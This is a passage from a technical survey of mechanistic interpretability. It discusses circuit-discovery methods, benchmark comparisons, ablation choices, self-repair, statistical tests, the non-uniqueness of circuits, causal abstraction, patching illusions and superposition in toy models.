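They also tested a smaller circuit with 13 heads, leaving out the backup heads, the negative heads and the loosely fitting ones. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, so it was more faithful than the 26-head circuit. It did worse than the 26-head circuit only when they removed further heads, which showed that it was missing components. Optimising for faithfulness alone would therefore have favoured the less complete circuit.

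### Automating the search

Automated methods search for circuits in a graph of the whole network, whose nodes are usually attention heads and MLPs. The graph for Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-parameter model from Google, has more than 79,000 edges when each head is split into four nodes.

ACDC, short for automatic circuit discovery, tests the edges one at a time. The researcher supplies a set of prompts, a corrupted version of each prompt, and a threshold. The algorithm works backwards from the output. At each edge, it replaces the value passing along the edge with the value from the corrupted prompt, then measures how far the model's output probabilities move from the original ones. If the change is below the threshold, the algorithm deletes the edge permanently. Otherwise, it restores the edge. The remaining edges are the circuit.

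This requires at least one run of the model per edge. The result can also depend on the order of testing, because if either of two edges is enough for the task, the algorithm deletes whichever it tests first and keeps the other.

*Attribution patching* is much faster because it estimates the effects of all edges from gradients, in a number of runs that does not grow with the number of edges. For an edge from component u to component v, the estimate is

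effect ≈ (a′ᵤ − aᵤ) · ∂m/∂xᵥ

where aᵤ and a′ᵤ are the outputs of u on the original and corrupted prompts, xᵥ is the input to v, and m is the quantity of interest, such as the logit difference. The formula assumes that m changes in a straight line as the activation changes.

That assumption can fail badly. Suppose m = min(a, 1), and the activation a is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Replacing 3 with 0 lowers m from 1 to 0. But m is flat at a = 3, so the gradient is zero and attribution patching gives an estimated effect of zero. *Integrated gradients* reduces this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the two values. With five points, at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3, the gradient is 1 at the first and 0 at the rest. The average is 0.2, so the estimated effect is 0.2 × (0 − 3) = −0.6. With more points, the estimate approaches the true value of −1. In transformers,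 the intermediate points can lie between the two prompts' input embeddings or between their activations at each layer, though using each layer's activations takes longer.

The researcher then keeps the highest-scoring edges. Because the method scores each edge separately, it can miss interactions between edges. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) derive the size of this error. When two small changes, Δ₁ and Δ₂, reach the same input of a component, their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects by approximately Δ₁ᵀQΔ₂, where Q is the matrix of second derivatives of m. Even exact single-edge scores omit this term.

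All these methods automate finding a circuit. But working out what its components do still largely requires human analysis (*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, 2026).

### How the methods compare

The most widely used comparison is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, selected four tasks: indirect-object sentences, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. To evaluate a circuit, they replace everything outside it with activations from a fixed partner prompt and calculate

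f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference and ∅ is the empty circuit, with every component ablated. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the model.

This score depends on how many edges the researcher keeps, so they evaluate each method at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. If Cₖ is the circuit with a proportion k of the edges, the two final scores are

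CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. CPR rewards circuits that do the task well. It can exceed 1, because a circuit without the components that suppress the right answer may prefer that answer more strongly than the model does. CMD measures the distance from the model's own behaviour, so lower is better and 0 is perfect. It is the relevant score for someone who wants to explain the model.

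The table gives CMD for selected methods. Where a method requires ablation, it uses activations from partner prompts. The last column gives AUROC, which measures how well each method recovered the edges of a known circuit. AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a random edge from the true circuit above a random edge from outside it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Llama-3.1 8B | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B | Harder science questions, Llama-3.1 8B | Known circuit (AUROC) |
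|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | – | – | – | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

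The gradient methods do far better than chance, and integrated gradients over inputs has the best average. Judging by the random scores, a random half of a model's edges seems useless for these tasks, because a method scores 0.75 if its circuits recover nothing until they include more than half of the edges and then improve steadily. However, half of the integral's range covers circuits with more than half of the edges, so a CMD near zero is weak evidence about how well very small circuits perform.

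*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an open competition on the benchmark. One team found that an edge's score can be positive on one sample of prompts and negative on another, so they re-estimated the scores on many resamples and discarded edges whose sign was unstable. Together with two other changes to how edges are selected, this lowered CMD on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small from 0.03 to 0.02. On the colour questions in Llama, the team's method did much worse than integrated gradients over inputs, with a CMD of 0.45 compared with 0.14. Another team averaged the scores of several methods and got the highest CPR on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, 2.43 compared with 1.85 for integrated gradients over inputs.

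The last column of the table is less encouraging. Information flow routes, which selects edges by vector similarity, without interventions, recovered the known circuit as well as integrated gradients over inputs did, despite far worse CMD scores on the other networks. Exact patching did worse than chance, though the researchers tested it on fewer examples because it is slow. A method can evidently find faithful circuits without being the best at finding the true one, but these results come from a single network.

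Tan and colleagues ran a broader test on networks from InterpBench. To make each network, someone writes a short program in the RASP language, the Tracr compiler turns it into transformer weights, and a new transformer learns to perform the same computation with weights more like those of an ordinary model. On 16 networks set aside for testing, their two new methods had median AUROCs of 0.946 and 0.950. One method learns from other networks with known circuits, and the other learns which edges to keep to preserve a model's output. Older methods, including ACDC and attribution patching, were competitive. These methods therefore often recover circuits well in these networks, but the networks are partly artificial, and there is no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for an ordinary transformer.

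### Do circuits carry over to other models and inputs?

Evidence for the indirect-object circuit outside GPT-2 small is limited. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that affected the logits directly, but some of them did not attend to the two names. The benchmark results show that faithful circuits for the task also exist in Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, but not that those circuits contain S-inhibition heads or follow the same steps, because the benchmark scores only the output.

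Even within one model, a task may not have a single circuit that covers all its inputs. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divided addition problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight. For each type, Sun ranked the edges in Gemma-2-2B by importance. Grouping types whose rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6 produced roughly five families. Problems with the longer number first were in a different family from problems with the longer number second, although the order makes no difference to the sum. Swapping the two lengths sometimes changed the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

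The number of families depends on the threshold, and at 0.4 all 64 types belong to one family. Most of the 79,000 edges presumably have little effect, so noise in their order may also lower the correlations. Still, if researchers find a circuit for "addition" using three-digit numbers, they can claim it only for those problems until someone tests it on others. A better protocol would divide the task into types before searching for circuits, then test each circuit on the other types.

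### Scores that change with the ablation

The 87% score for the indirect-object circuit depends on choices that Wang and colleagues could reasonably have made differently. They described the circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions but tested it by ablating whole nodes. Miller and colleagues repeated the test on edges, and the median score rose well above 100%. Scores fell when they used resample ablation instead of mean ablation, and when they ablated every token position. Scores rose as they used more sentences to compute the mean.

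A circuit's score also depends on whether the results are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the averages gives 2 ÷ 2.25, or 89%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, while Miller and colleagues found substantially higher scores on the same circuit when they averaged the percentages.

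Some of these disagreements arise because different ablations define different tasks. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a compiled transformer that computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One edge carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Resample ablation preserves this information, so the edge appears unnecessary, whereas zero ablation destroys it and makes the edge essential. An earlier study used resample ablation to search for the circuit but compared the results with the circuit needed under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues compared them with the circuit needed under resample ablation instead, all three search algorithms they tested recovered it perfectly.

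For the John-and-Mary sentences, a circuit found with zero ablation would include the components that decide a name should come next, while one found with mean ablation would leave them out. Either approach is valid, so researchers should state whether they want to explain that decision, choose the ablation accordingly before they search, and test edges by ablating edges. Publishing the scores under other reasonable choices would also let readers judge how much the conclusion depends on the choice of ablation.

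### Backup heads and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected the model to fail. Other heads contributed more than before, and the negative name movers suppressed the correct answer less, with one even beginning to support it.

Before the removal, four of the eight backup heads behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one favoured the first "John", and one attended to the second. Wang and colleagues selected the eight using an arbitrary cut-off of 2% in effect size. They suggested that the model learned this redundancy because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but did not test the idea.

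This compensation, known as *self-repair* or the hydra effect, undermines the simplest use of ablation. The 5% drop after removing the name movers could suggest that they hardly matter, although they account for most of the intact model's performance on the task. The four heads that recalled a secret code in Xu's model showed a similar pattern. High faithfulness does not rule out the problem, since the 13-head circuit was highly faithful but included no backup heads.

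Path patching helps because it holds the other heads fixed, so they cannot compensate during the measurement of a direct effect. To find backup heads, researchers also need to remove the proposed circuit and search again in what remains. They should report the largest completeness gap they can find, rather than an average over random sets, which missed the problem in this case.

### Single prompts and worst cases

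A circuit can also have a good average score but fail on many individual sentences. Miller and colleagues found that the middle half of the indirect-object circuit's scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent. Such extreme scores can occur when the model barely favors one name over the other, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. The wide spread in the middle half is harder to dismiss, and it means the circuit's average is close to the model's partly because sentences on which the circuit is too strong offset those on which it is too weak.

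The circuit did help Wang and colleagues predict where the model would go wrong. If the model rules out whichever name occurs twice, repeating both names should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the opening that introduces Mary and John and the part where John gives something away. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase.

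This is good evidence that the model relies on detecting duplicates. However, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a person could have thought of these sentences without knowing about the circuit. They found that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well, which never happens in the original sentences, so their analysis does not explain how the model fails.

A stronger protocol would report the whole distribution of scores and search for prompts on which the circuit and the model disagree. When the model's preference is weak, the plain difference in logits is more informative than a percentage. Mueller and colleagues keep a private test set with names and objects that do not appear in the public data. This tests generalisation, but random new sentences are unlikely to include the ones where the circuit and the model disagree most.

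### Is the circuit better than chance?

A faithfulness score needs something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three requirements into statistical tests:

- *Equivalence*: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other.
- *Independence*: once the circuit is removed, the performance of the rest should be unrelated to that of the full model.
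- *Minimality*: removing any edge should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To obtain irrelevant edges for comparison, the researchers added random paths to the circuit.

They applied the tests to two compiled circuits and four that researchers had found in trained transformers. The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation. The greater-than circuit completes phrases such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

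| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits from GPT-2 small failed every test, while the induction and docstring circuits come from much smaller models. About 20% of the edges in the indirect-object circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, could be removed without much loss of faithfulness. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding on minimality, which concerned heads rather than edges and allowed a different set K for each head.

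The equivalence test ignores the size of the differences between the circuit and the model, so a circuit that was 0.1% weaker than the model on every prompt would fail, while one with large errors in both directions could pass. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the data did not reveal a problem, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests would miss one. Testing whether the average difference lies within a margin chosen in advance would fix the first weakness, and simulations with deliberately damaged circuits would show how often the tests miss real faults.

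The circuits did much better when Shi and colleagues compared them with random ones. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so they are not arbitrary, even though they are neither complete nor minimal. The damage caused by removing a circuit was a less reliable measure. When ablation used activations from corrupted prompts, removing the indirect-object circuit appeared to do more harm than removing the entire model, but this anomaly disappeared under zero ablation.

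Random circuits in a trained model are one standard of comparison. Another is the same search on a model that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis, without a correction for the number of tests, reported brain regions that responded to the people's emotions. The equivalent check for a circuit is to randomise the network's weights, run the whole analysis again, and see whether it returns an equally good explanation. If researchers repeat this with B random networks, the p-value is

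p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the real one) ÷ (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, none of which matches the real one, p = 1/21, or about 0.048.

*The Dead Salmons* demonstrates the problem using probes, simple classifiers trained on a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. For circuits, it cites earlier work by Méloux and colleagues, who searched toy models exhaustively and found plausible circuit explanations even in random networks.

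This can happen because faithfulness measures how closely a circuit matches its network, even if the circuit is accurately reproducing a meaningless function. This objection applies less to the indirect-object circuit, since a random network would not choose the right name 99.3% of the time. The more serious risk is that the search would find an equally convincing circuit in a network that lacks the proposed mechanism but otherwise has much in common with the original.

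Full randomisation is therefore a weak test. *The Dead Salmons* also recommends milder controls, such as re-randomising one block of layers or using a partly trained version of the model. For the indirect-object task, a useful control would keep the early layers, which detect the repeated name, and randomise the later ones, where the name movers are. If a search still reported name movers in the randomised layers, its result would not depend on what those layers had learned.

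## Does a behaviour have only one circuit?

A circuit can beat every random control even when other circuits pass the same tests. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, applied this idea to explanations of neural networks. They fixed the behaviour and the criteria, then counted the explanations that met them. In networks small enough to search exhaustively, they almost always found more than one.

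### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues distinguish two ways to search for an explanation. In *where-then-what*, a researcher finds a circuit that reproduces the behaviour, then works out what its parts compute. In *what-then-where*, the researcher starts with a candidate algorithm and searches the network for activations that act like the algorithm's variables.

They tried both on networks that had learned exclusive-or (XOR), with two hidden layers of three neurons each. For where-then-what, they ran every possible circuit as a separate network and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to assign a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each neuron in these circuits, requiring the neuron's activation to match the gate's output on every input. One network contained 85 perfect circuits with 45,543 valid interpretations, an average of 536 per circuit. For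 what-then-where, they tested only two algorithms on this network and found 159 ways to map them onto its neurons, all with perfect scores under intervention.

In a second XOR network of the same size, one neuron in the first hidden layer can have two roles. To treat this neuron as a logic gate, we have to choose a cut-off above which its activation counts as 1, and two cut-offs work.

| Inputs | XOR | Activation of P | Cut-off at −0.003 | Cut-off at 0.321 |
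|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | between the two cut-offs | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |

P computes "not both" with the lower cut-off and "neither" with the higher one. Q's activation falls in the same order, so Q allows both readings too. XOR is true when "not both" is true and "neither" is false. So one valid interpretation has P computing "not both" and Q computing "neither", and another swaps them.

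Some of this ambiguity arises because the search allowed only gates with two possible outputs. P distinguishes three cases, and its activation is better described as falling as the number of 1s rises. Interventions were also more selective, as only four of 56 formulas for XOR aligned perfectly with this network. Two of those four differ only in which activations count as true. Relabelling does not explain all the ambiguity, though, because either of two neurons could stand for "A or B" in the same formula.

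As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* (2026) also found more equivalent circuits in wider networks, and only a weak link between uniqueness and training methods that encourage sparsity.

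A behaviour can have several circuits even without superposition. The XOR networks have more neurons in each layer than they have inputs, and each network learns a single task. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to four. Spare capacity therefore seems to make the problem worse, whereas we expect superposition when capacity is scarce.

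### Different circuits for the same copying task

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can check whether repeated searches find the same one. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues did this with a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). The model reads five random words, a target word and ten other words, then the first five again, and it should continue with the target. There were five conditions, with words drawn from one of four bands of frequency in the training data or from a control mixture. The researchers ran ACDC, the edge-by-edge search, three times per condition on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

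They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in either. In the largest model, circuits from different frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.366, only slightly below the 0.385 for circuits from the *same* band. In the smallest model the figures were 0.763 and 0.795. Word frequency did affect which edges ACDC selected, but much less than repeating the search on a new sample did. The low overlap between bands in the largest model is therefore little evidence that it copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

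Edges that appeared in only one condition might still do specialised work there. To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues added them to the edges found in all five conditions and measured the gain in accuracy:

transfer = average gain on the other conditions ÷ gain on the edges' own condition

A value of 1 means no specialisation, and a value near 0 means that the edges help only where the search found them. The values ranged from 0.81 in the smallest model to 0.97 in the largest. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy on their own. Swapping internal activations between frequency bands also gave no reliable sign that the computations differed between bands.

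A test that finds no difference may be insensitive, so the researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. Their method detected that these models used different components for copying and for answering from memory.

One result from the 1.4-billion-parameter model fits less well: circuits found on rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common ones, but circuits found on common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the rare-word circuits being larger. In a second task, subject-verb agreement, rare-word circuits were not consistently larger and the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models, which supports their explanation. They did not test for specialisation at particular token positions or among the features inside a component.

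This problem is milder than the one in the XOR networks, where the competing explanations involved different algorithms. Here the lists of edges differ, but the mechanism appears to be the same. The connections between previous-token heads and induction heads were 85–100% common to all conditions. Someone who ran ACDC once would have been right that the model uses induction, but wrong to present the full list of edges as the only circuit. Repeating the search and keeping the edges that recur would give a more stable list. Before claiming that two circuits are different mechanisms, researchers should test each one on the other's inputs.

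### Matching a network to an algorithm

*Causal abstraction* makes the what-then-where strategy precise. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if we can map the network's activations to the algorithm's variables so that intervening on either has the same effect. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should be completed with "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task uses one intermediate variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name.

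To test the algorithm, we take a second sentence in which the giver is the person named first, and copy the variable's value from that sentence into the algorithm's run on the first sentence. The algorithm now outputs "Kristi". We then make the corresponding change in the network and check whether it also outputs "Kristi". The proportion of sentence pairs on which the algorithm and the network agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

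The corresponding change depends on where the network stores the variable. An *alignment map* φ is an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations h in new coordinates, some of which stand for the variable. The intervention is

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h), with the variable's coordinates taken from the other sentence)

If φ leaves the activations as they are, the variable has to occupy particular neurons. *Distributed alignment search*, the standard method, learns a rotation, so the variable can lie along any direction or set of directions. The definition of causal abstraction also permits a far more complicated φ.

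Sutter and colleagues prove that without a limit on φ, the definition excludes almost nothing. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has some activations that would produce each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
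- The network solves the task.

Any algorithm for the task is then an abstraction of the network, as long as the interventions use values that real inputs can produce. Roughly, because the activations reveal the input, a complicated enough map can compute the value each variable should have. After an intervention changes those values, the inverse map can produce activations that lead to whatever output the algorithm requires. The map does the algorithm's computation, and the network contributes little more than a record of its input.

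The experiments go further than the theorem because they include networks that cannot do the task. When φ was a small neural network, the algorithm aligned perfectly with *randomly initialised* Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but the most complicated map scored nearly 100% throughout training. Rotations scored well only after the model had learned the task.

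Learning such a map is not always possible in practice. On a simpler task, one algorithm stayed near 50% under every type of map, probably because even the most complicated map was too small. On the indirect-object task, φ's accuracy fell sharply when Sutter and colleagues tested it on sentences with names it had not seen in training. Testing on new sentences with familiar names had not exposed this problem, so researchers should also test on unseen names.

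The other remedy is to allow only linear maps such as rotations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) supports this by observing that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. But most searches have used linear tools, which would tend to miss such a variable. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps only where there is reason to think the features are linear, and otherwise see no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity.

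### Directions that work without being used

Linear maps can mislead too. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching along a direction can change a model's answer in the expected way even if the model does not normally use that direction.

Their example is a network that copies a number x through three hidden units:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

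output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

Unit 3 carries the signal. Unit 1 also contains x, but it is *disconnected*, meaning the output does not depend on it. Unit 2 is *dormant*, meaning it could affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5. Patching unit 3 changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. Patching unit 1 or unit 2 alone does nothing. Now patch along the direction halfway between units 1 and 2, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two runs differ by 4/√2 along v, so the patch adds

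(4/√2) × v = (2, 2, 0)

The hidden units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This patch works as well as patching unit 3. The difference between the runs comes from the disconnected unit, and the patch uses that difference to switch on the dormant unit. The example has one feature and three dimensions, so superposition is not the cause.

Transformers have plenty of room for such directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activation space have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction that controls which of the two names the name movers attend to. They looked in the residual stream after layer 8, where Wang and colleagues' circuit passes this information on, and in the layer 8 MLP, which is not in the circuit. They then removed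 the part of each direction that later weights map to zero and patched again.

| What they patched | Reduction in the logit difference | Answers changed to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

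The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect, while the MLP direction lost most of its effect. Patching one direction in the MLP had a large effect, but patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer (first row). The layer might contain two signals about the names that normally cancel, but Makelov and colleagues think this is implausible because they would expect to find such a pair in every MLP layer between two communicating heads.

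Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed distributed alignment search, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the same test to unit 3 of the toy network, which is obviously the correct answer. Unit 3's direction splits into an ignored part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). In the example above, patching along the remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so by this test unit 3 would count as an illusion.

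That figure depends on leaving the remainder at its original length of about 0.45. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, which makes the output 5 again. The remainder of the misleading direction v also gives 5 at length 1, and it gives 2.6 at its original length. The test treats the two directions alike at either length, so it cannot detect the illusion in the network that was built to illustrate it. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden layer would give v the role of unit 3. In a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream.

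Wu and colleagues also object that changing only 4.2% of answers amounts to finding nothing. They obtained nearly the same figures, 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. They point out that the logit difference can halve without changing any answers, for example when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already defended using the logit difference in the original paper, arguing that circuits often spread a signal over several components, so a component that reliably halves the difference matters.

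The two sides agree on most of the facts. Wu and colleagues regard such directions as genuine discoveries about how the network would respond, which is a fair description if the goal is only to control the output. But a successful patch is not enough evidence of what the model does without intervention. A researcher should also patch the whole component and check that the direction still has its effect after removing the part of it that later weights ignore.

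### Can stronger tests single out one circuit?

A 2026 series of posts called *Which Circuit is it?* returned to small XOR networks to find tests that could distinguish rival circuits. Two candidates, circuits 34 and 44, matched the full network about equally well on ordinary, noisy and extreme inputs, so *Poking and Editing the Circuits* compared them under interventions. When the experimenters changed neurons inside the circuit within their normal range, circuit 34 predicted the full network's response slightly better. Extreme values inside the circuit did not distinguish the two, because nearly every candidate passed. Extreme values outside the circuit changed the behaviour whichever candidate they tested, so neither circuit included everything that could affect it.

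*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, the next post, divides the network into the circuit and the rest, and swaps each part between runs on different inputs. Several candidates got perfect scores on tests of whether the circuit was sufficient and necessary for the behaviour. Number 34 stood out only when the experimenters tested whether the rest of the network could produce the behaviour without the circuit, and whether disturbing the rest would destroy the behaviour. Even then, several versions of number 34 with the same neurons but different edges remained exactly tied.

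These tests resemble the completeness and independence tests that GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit failed. But the posts cover only one tiny network, and they don't guarantee that adding tests will eventually rule out all but one circuit.

Choosing the simplest candidate by sparsity did not single out one explanation either in the experiments of Méloux and colleagues. They question whether a researcher should reject an entirely different account because it has one more node. They suggest stricter versions of causal abstraction, which would require researchers to account for all of the network's states and justify leaving out any component.

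### When does uniqueness matter?

Perhaps a behaviour doesn't need a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation only has to predict or control behaviour. Physicists, for example, use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. If two circuits give the same results in everything a researcher will ever do with a model, choosing between them has no practical value.

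Explanations can agree on every test so far and then disagree on the next one. In the three-unit network, the patching experiments fit both the claim that x travels through unit 3 and the claim that it travels along v. If we delete unit 2, the first claim implies that the output will stay the same, and the second implies that it will change. The output stays the same because unit 2 was always zero, so the first claim is right. Someone who used v only to steer the intact network would never notice the mistake, but someone who relied on the second claim to prune or retrain the network could.

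Whether uniqueness matters therefore depends on the claim. Researchers need to rule out rival circuits if they claim that a model computes its answer in a particular way, but not if they claim only that patching a direction changes the answer on certain prompts. They need to exclude at least the rivals that would lead to different predictions about the inputs and changes of interest. Which circuits count as rivals also depends on the choice of ablation, as Miller and colleagues argue. A claim to have identified a circuit should therefore state the ablation, the interventions and maps allowed, and how many other circuits the researcher found that passed the same tests.

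## What does superposition do to a circuit?

A behaviour can have several circuits, and superposition creates the reverse problem by making one component belong to many circuits at once. Nobody has a complete list of the features in a large language model, so researchers study the effect mainly in toy models, where they choose the features themselves.

### Three features in two dimensions

The standard toy model comes from the 2022 work of Elhage and colleagues. It compresses n feature values into m dimensions and then tries to recover them:

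h = Wf

f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The vector f holds the feature values, most of which are zero on any given input. Column wᵢ of W is the direction that represents feature i, and b is a learned offset for each feature. If every direction has length 1 and b is zero, the value read back for feature i is

f̂ᵢ = ReLU(fᵢ + the sum of (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ over all other features j)

The sum is the interference from features whose directions overlap with wᵢ.

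Now place three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2), w₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The dot product of any two feature directions is −½. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, the three readings before the ReLU are 1, −½ and −½. The ReLU turns the negative readings into zeros, so the model recovers all three values exactly. If features 1 and 2 are both active at 1, each lowers the other's reading by ½, and the model outputs ½, ½ and 0. If all three are active at 1, their directions cancel and h is zero, as it is when none are active.

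When only features 1 and 2 are active, a decoder built for the case where feature 3 is absent could still recover both values from h. No decoder can recover the values when all three features are active, because h doesn't contain enough information to determine them.

Training leads to arrangements like this one. Elhage and colleagues gave the model five features and two dimensions. When the features were often active, the model stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When the features were equally important and each was active only 5% of the time, it stored all five in directions that formed a regular pentagon.

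Shi and colleagues calculate when sharing reduces error in their example of two on/off features stored in one number. If each feature is present with probability p, sharing gives an expected squared error of 2p², while storing one feature and always reading the other as absent gives p. Sharing is better when p is below ½, and at p = 0.01 its error is fifty times smaller.

### Ablations with side effects

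To find out what depends on feature 1, a researcher might set the first coordinate of h to zero. This removes exactly the direction of feature 1, because w₁ lies along that coordinate. The table shows the values the model then reads back for the three features, and the values it reads back when the second coordinate is zeroed instead.

| Active features | No ablation | First coordinate zeroed | Second coordinate zeroed |
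|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, ¾, 0 | 0, ¼, ¼ |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, ¾ | 0, ¼, ¼ |
| 1 and 2 | ½, ½, 0 | 0, ¾, 0 | ½, 0, 0 |

The first ablation removes feature 1 but also weakens features 2 and 3 when either occurs alone. When features 1 and 2 occur together, it raises the reading of feature 2 from ½ to ¾, because feature 1 no longer suppresses feature 2. That suppression is a by-product of storage, since the model's only task is to reproduce each feature, but the researcher might mistake it for a circuit. Zeroing the second coordinate makes features 2 and 3 indistinguishable, so anything that depends on telling them apart would fail.

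This is why Elhage and colleagues warn that under superposition, researchers cannot simply remove a feature's direction, even if they know which direction it is. A clean ablation would subtract only feature 1's contribution, f₁w₁. That requires the true value of f₁, but the model reads ½ instead of 1 when feature 2 is also active.

In a wide layer, any two features overlap less, but many more features overlap. Researchers can look for side effects of an ablation by running the ablated model on unrelated tasks, but if they find none, that result applies only to the tasks they tried.

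### How wide must a layer be?

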